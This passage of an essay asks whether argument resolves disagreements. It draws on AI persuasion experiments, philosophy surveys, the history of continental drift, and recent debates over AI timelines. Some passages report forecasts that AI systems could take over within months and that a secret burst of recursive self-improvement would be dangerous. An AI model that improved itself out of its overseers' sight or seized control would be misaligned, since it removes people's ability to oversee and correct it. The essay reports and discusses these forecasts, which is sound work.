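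People whose beliefs shifted also may not have changed how they judge evidence. Suppose Carl has read that a doctor hid data linking vaccines to autism, and he comes to think the link less likely after an AI shows him that the story is false. If he reads a similar story about another vaccine next week and believes it straight away, his standard of evidence hasn't changed.

To find out whether conversation changes people's standards of evidence or only their beliefs, researchers would have to test how people judge new claims that nobody has discussed with them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) comes closest to this. People believed false claims less after discussing them with an AI, but they showed no lasting improvement in telling true claims from false ones on their own.

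There is a little evidence that conversation can change standards of evidence. In their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people also became slightly less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't mentioned. They may have become more demanding about evidence for secret plots in general, or they may just have concluded that such plots are rarer than they had thought, which would be a change in their prior.

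The two sides also did not meet in the middle, because the AI had instructions to defend one position and nothing the participant said could change them. The researchers had chosen that position, and in the election studies that Science News describes, AI models could move Harris supporters towards Trump or Trump supporters towards Harris. If Ruth and Carl each spent an evening with a model that argued for the other's view, they might end up closer together without having spoken to each other, but they would probably end up further apart if each chose a model that agreed with them.

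## What happens to these disagreements over years and decades

The persuasion experiments followed people for ten months at most, but some disputes have run for decades. Records of these disputes are messier than experimental data because nobody chose at random who heard which argument. They can still show whether a group came to agree, and sometimes whether its members changed their minds or younger people with other views replaced them.

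### Eleven years of philosophy

Philosophers should be good at resolving disagreements through dialogue, since they argue for a living and train for years to follow an opponent's reasoning. In November 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers Survey, putting 30 questions, such as whether God exists, to 931 philosophers at 99 departments in Europe, North America and Australasia. In 2020 they asked the same questions again, along with 70 new ones.

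The second survey went to far more philosophers, and 1,785 of the 7,685 invited completed it. To compare the two surveys, Bourget and Chalmers used only the 648 respondents from the kind of department the first survey had covered. They also looked separately at people who had answered both times.

| Share who hold each view (%) | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
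|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no God | 72.8 | 74.2 | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| The mind is physical | 56.5 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| There are objective moral truths | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| We can know some things without relying on experience | 71.1 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 71.5 |

At this rate, philosophers would need centuries to agree about whether the mind is physical. The biggest shift on any question in Bourget and Chalmers's surveys was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standard for "knowing" something is the same in every conversation. They measure each answer's popularity against the average for all the answers to that question. The next biggest shift was 6.7 points towards non-classical logic, but the share who chose non-classical logic rose by only 1.6 points. Many people left classical logic for "other", a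 category that included anyone who gave more than one answer, and the 2020 form made giving several answers easier.

Among people who answered both surveys, most totals shifted by less than 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers think this supports the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But the totals would also stay the same if twenty atheists had become believers and twenty believers had become atheists. The surveys are better evidence that philosophers aren't converging than that none of them ever changes their mind.

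In the last row of the table, belief in knowledge without experience rose by 3.7 points across the departments but fell by 2.4 among the people who answered twice, so the rise probably came from newcomers. Bourget and Chalmers found that this was common, and that the views that gained more in departments than among individuals were often the ones younger philosophers preferred.

Most philosophers wouldn't see the lack of agreement as a sign of bad reasoning. In 2020, 70 per cent said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 per cent said they can't.

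### Whether philosophy makes progress

In 2015 Chalmers argued that philosophers as a group have not moved far towards the truth on the big questions, though he did not deny that they make progress on smaller ones. His evidence was the first survey, in which answers to major questions typically split between 50–50 and 70–30 once he left out the undecided.

One objection is that a question counts as big only while people still disagree about it, and physicists disagree about string theory too. Chalmers therefore thinks we should start from the big questions of the past and see what became of them. Some chemists still doubted in 1900 that atoms were real, and nobody in the field does now. Philosophers are still arguing about mind and body centuries after Hobbes and Descartes, as Philosophy Now's *The P Word* points out. The article adds that agreement wouldn't guarantee truth. Its author and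 Chalmers both think the physicalist majority is probably wrong.

According to Chalmers, this happens because a philosopher can usually reject one premise of an opponent's argument without giving up much else. If an argument shows that physicalism has a strange consequence, a physicalist can accept the consequence or deny the step that leads to it. A chemist who rejects a measurement that fifty laboratories have repeated has to give up far more. So philosophers who argue well tend to end up with a more sophisticated disagreement, in which each side knows which premise the other denies. If Chalmers is right, it would be normal to understand an opponent and keep one's own view, as the woman in Kappel's example does.

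Some philosophers reply that this way of counting misses the questions people have answered. An article on OUPblog gives an example from the philosophy of history. In the 1960s, philosophers asked how one historical event could cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others then developed accounts on which a cause needs only a less direct connection to a law, and the puzzle lost its force. Philosophers still discuss causes in history, but they now ask different questions.

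*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) suggests looking for progress in small research communities instead of in the whole profession. Perhaps one community has already answered a big question, and the rest of the profession hasn't noticed because the other communities disagree.

The 2020 survey shows why this is risky. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who gave a definite answer, 78 per cent believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists may know something the others don't, but believers are also more likely to want to spend their careers on the subject, so agreement within a small community may only reflect who joined it. The example from the philosophy of history is a better reply to Chalmers, although it concerns a narrower question than the ones he had in mind.

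### How geologists came to accept that continents move

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and so do some of their rock formations. Fossils of a freshwater reptile, *Mesosaurus*, have been found in both Brazil and southern Africa. Wegener also pointed to the marks of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot.

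Most geologists rejected continental drift, especially in the United States. Some explained the fossils by land bridges that had since disappeared. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to push continents through solid rock. Around 1930 the geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents along, but most sceptics remained unconvinced. The lack of a strong enough force therefore can't have been their only objection, though it is usually given as the main one.

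The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists also objected to Wegener's method. They thought a good scientist should consider several hypotheses and weigh the evidence for each, and Wegener seemed to have picked one and looked for support. If she is right, the dispute was partly about standards of evidence, and for about forty years neither side persuaded the other.

New evidence began to arrive in the 1950s. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. British researchers found that old rocks in Europe and North America pointed to different positions for the magnetic pole, and that the positions roughly matched if you closed up the Atlantic. Keith Runcorn, who had first tried to explain such data without moving the continents, changed his mind in 1956, but many geologists didn't trust the method.

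In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested a test that was harder to dismiss. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. If new seabed forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads out on both sides, it should record those reversals as magnetic stripes, with the same pattern on each side of the ridge. The widths of the stripes should depend on when the reversals happened and how fast the seabed moves. If it moves 4 centimetres a year, a reversal 700,000 years ago should leave an edge 28 kilometres from the ridge on each side. Other scientists were working out the dates from lava on land.

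In 1966, measurements by the research ship *Eltanin* in the South Pacific showed that the magnetic stripes on one side of a mid-ocean ridge were a nearly perfect mirror image of those on the other. The widths of the stripes also fitted the dates of known reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Within a few years, most Earth scientists accepted that continents move.

I attribute most of this to the new evidence. A sceptic could date lava in California or read a magnetometer without believing in drift, so he could check the prediction by methods he already trusted. Wegener's fossil evidence lacked this advantage because his opponents had another explanation for the fossils. Argument also helped, since Vine and Matthews had to work out what drift implied before anyone knew what to look for.

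Standards changed as well. Geologists accepted moving continents in the 1960s although they still didn't agree on what drove them, so they had either dropped their demand for a mechanism or never meant it as strictly as they said. Oreskes also describes a shift across the field from observing rocks in the landscape towards measuring with instruments. But this shift did not necessarily come first and make the evidence acceptable, since the success of the magnetic stripes was itself a good reason to trust instruments more.

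### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The geologists don't fit this well, since they changed their views on continental drift within a few years. J. Tuzo Wilson, a Canadian geophysicist, opposed drift in the 1950s and was one of its leading advocates by 1965. Planck's account does fit Jeffreys, who rejected drift until he died in 1989, aged 97.

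In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues tested Planck's idea by studying how British scientists responded to Darwin in the ten years after *On the Origin of Species*. Older scientists were slower to accept evolution, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, the star's collaborators published about 20 per cent fewer papers in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

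Azoulay and his colleagues found that few of the stars were in a position to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals when they died. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous person in a field that person had shaped.

This is good evidence that some ideas are considered only after somebody leaves the field. If persuasion alone decided which ideas were considered, a star's death shouldn't have changed who entered the field. But the study counts papers, not beliefs, and a newcomer may be working on a different question without contradicting anything the star said. An 8 per cent rise is also compatible with many people changing their minds while everyone is still alive.

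### Why one conversation takes years

Two people who disagree mostly have to rely on talking to each other, whereas a field can wait for new evidence or for a generation of researchers to die. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argues in *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* that people who see the world through different frames commonly take years to work through a dispute. He compares their expectations to those of people who start a diet after watching a film in which the hero masters karate in a three-minute montage. Each expects to explain the other's mistake in five minutes, and after twenty hours both still think the other is missing the point.

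Arnold gives five reasons:

1. Complex beliefs take a long time to explain. The whole job may need only thirty hours, but people rarely spend more than four at once, and then they don't get round to the rest.
2. They also take time to absorb. You might accept that a certain social pattern sometimes occurs, and believe it properly only after you have noticed it a few times over the next year.
3. Bad explanations do damage. If the first three people who told you about an idea were foolish, you may stop listening to the fourth. Inferential distance makes this worse, because a good argument with steps missing sounds like a bad one.
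4. People sometimes need a particular explanation at a particular moment, and nobody knows in advance which.
5. People don't like to believe what their friends think is ridiculous, so they may have to wait for their friends to change first.

*Why We Disagree*, another essay from the same community, adds that a reader who has thought about a subject for five minutes may already have a dozen objections to a view. If the view's author persuades him to drop one after days of discussion, he still has the others. Suppose he began with even odds and has ten independent objections, each of which halves the odds. He then puts the odds that the view is right at 1 to 1,024. Giving up one objection changes them to 1 to 512, so his credence is still only about 0.2 per cent. It is reasonable for him to move so little, but his opponent will think he wasn't listening.

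Several commenters on Arnold's essay thought he was making excuses. One said that people have no incentive to settle their disagreements, and often have a reason not to. They may actually want different things, but find it more comfortable to argue about strategy. Another said that if two people have debated for a month without progress, either their method is broken or one of them isn't trying. He had argued with people about website design, and thought that "which design is better" contained at least ten separate questions, some of them testable. In his experience, people felt threatened when he offered to run the tests.

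These are impressions from one small community, and Arnold admits he may never have seen a dispute of this length resolve completely. The critics are probably right about most arguments. But in the eight-week study of forecasters, participants were paid and had a method and a good reason to cooperate, and the gap still hardly changed. Better methods might shorten these disputes from ten years to five, as one commenter suggested, without making them quick to resolve.

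### Yudkowsky's long argument

One of Arnold's examples is a debate that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought an AI might quickly pull far ahead of everyone else through *recursive self-improvement*, which means improving its own design and then using the improved design to improve itself again. Hanson expected progress to come from many sources and spread through the economy, as it had with earlier technologies. He also objected that Yudkowsky was relying on his own new theories about intelligence instead of theories that researchers had already tested on many cases. They didn't reach agreement.

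In 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a series of typed conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo asked how far his mind had been changed by the arguments of Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance more gradually. Yudkowsky didn't remember the arguments changing his mind at all. He said he had changed it because of events such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and the success of deep learning in general. Engineers had got impressive results just by using far more computing power, before any AI had redesigned itself.

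The two men agreed on what had happened but drew different lessons from it. Ngo thought it showed that powerful abstract ideas become less reliable when applied to the real world. In his view, if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming, they should have trusted the theory of self-improvement less. Yudkowsky thought the theory was still correct about its own subject, and that something else had happened first. He thought his mistake was spending so long on Hanson's objections that he missed a duller way Hanson could be wrong.

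They also cleared up some misunderstandings. Yudkowsky had said that humanity should prepare for a miracle. Ngo took "miracle" to mean something with almost no chance of happening, which would make no sense to prepare for. Yudkowsky put the chance that one would save us below 10 per cent, but not close to zero. Soon afterwards, Ngo said he was much less sure how far they disagreed.

Yudkowsky and Ngo still disagreed about evidence. Yudkowsky relied heavily on expected utility theory, which describes a rational agent as weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted, perhaps in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because humans reached the Moon using the same general ability to pursue goals that had evolved for survival on the savannah. That argument looks weak to someone who judges a theory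 by its predictions, because anybody could have fitted the Moon landing to the theory afterwards.

Yudkowsky doubted that he could persuade Ngo by argument. He thought people would have to work through a few dozen exercises themselves, finding ways to take money from an agent whose choices broke the theory's rules. He said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed". The situation resembles the disagreements Fogelin described, and also what Godden and Brenner say about learning a concept. The exercises could be a rational way to persuade someone if Godden and Brenner are right, but they could also just train a person to see the theory everywhere.

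Christiano and Yudkowsky talked in the same series, and spent a long time looking for something to bet on. They disagreed about how AI would transform the world, but expected much the same from the next few years. They eventually settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in time. By Bayes' rule, someone who had been evenly split between the two men should now favour Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. That is a modest shift for such a long conversation, and the question tested only a small part of their disagreement.

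Events have since changed Christiano's views a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that he wants developers to pause. He and Yudkowsky may now be equally alarmed without agreeing about why.

### Two views of AI's future, month by month

A more recent dispute is easier to follow because both sides publish dated views. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, described a future in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for this. Twelve days later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to change the world over decades,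 because people and organisations take that long to adapt.

The first exchanges went badly. The *AI 2027* team called the main disagreement "paradigmatic" in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The two sides disagreed even about how to read the same survey, which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor took the second figure as a sign of slow adoption. The *AI 2027* team answered that hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

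In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they found it hard to meet their opponents in the middle. Each view is a set of assumptions, terms and ways of reading evidence that support each other, so someone who takes half of each may contradict himself. Their opponents kept asking them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and thought it a weakness that they couldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such scenarios made sense only if you already accepted their opponents' view.

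They had also said that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Scott Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. They thought this missed the point, because they had already argued that human ability depends mostly on tools and not on biology. After reading his reply several times, they still couldn't tell where he agreed with them. They preferred moderated conversations, where people could ask stupid questions and get an answer at once, and had held eight to ten of them in a year.

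In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint list of eleven points in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that companies should be more open about safety, that nobody should let current AI systems control anything critical, and that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous.

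Several of the points of agreement are conditional. Both teams accepted that AI is a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best humans can, and that if it reached that level within ten years, nothing would be normal. They disagreed about whether it would. Both also expected AI to beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, so high scores would be weak evidence for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests are a poor guide to real work, while the *AI 2027* team thinks the gap between test performance and real work is smaller.

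They also agreed, for about a year, that AI at that level would probably not arrive before 2029. When they agreed, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, two years later than it had been in April, and his colleagues' forecasts were later still.

In April 2026, the *AI 2027* team shortened its forecasts, citing new models and new measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The team hardly changed them in August. Then METR estimated that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given a chance below 4 per cent of such a large effect by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues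 said they now all expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the other view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They still think that people and institutions, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of change. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

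Their emphasis has changed, though. In 2025 they said they seldom discussed recursive self-improvement because it couldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework was correct unless something like self-improvement broke the pattern, and in November they put measuring self-improvement first on their research agenda. They don't say whether their opponents' arguments or the progress of AI prompted this. They had already conceded in 2025 that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong.

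Through discussion, both sides saw what they had in common and what they should measure. Only one side changed its forecasts, and it did so when new data came in. The two teams probably disagree more about timing now than when they signed the list.

Mowshowitz, who thinks the new forecasts go a little too far, complained that people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. But it isn't unreasonable to give more weight to an outside group than to companies with something to sell, as Bob would have done with the local reporter.

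### Agreement at the speed of science

In *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compares how science deals with people's different priors to how a court deals with their different biases. A judge throws out rumours, even though a perfect reasoner would learn something from them, because a court has to reach verdicts that people with different biases can accept. Scientists likewise set aside a lot of suggestive evidence and wait for results so strong that priors stop mattering.

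Suppose one person gives a claim odds of 1 to 999 and another gives it odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false raises their credences to about 1 per cent and 71 per cent, so they still disagree widely. Evidence that is 100,000 times as probable raises both above 99 per cent.

The arithmetic works only if both people accept the same likelihoods, and people who differ over standards don't. One of Cotra's examples of a scientific rule is that researchers should announce their method and predictions in advance. Like an adversarial collaboration, this makes it more embarrassing to find fault with the test afterwards, though it can't stop people from doing so.

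Waiting for strong evidence can take decades. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius first estimated how far carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra thinks scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus. Although Arrhenius's speculation was right, Cotra doesn't want governments to act on speculation in general, because she expects this would lead to vaccine bans more often than to sensible rules for AI. She had some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, although she strongly disagrees with them about the risk.

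She worries that AI moves faster than the studies. Geologists could wait fifty years for the *Eltanin* because the continents were moving only a few centimetres a year. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked slightly more slowly with AI tools. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with newer tools, the design no longer worked. Programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they brought because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI. Cotra still thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing in time, partly because rapid progress gives them so much to test.
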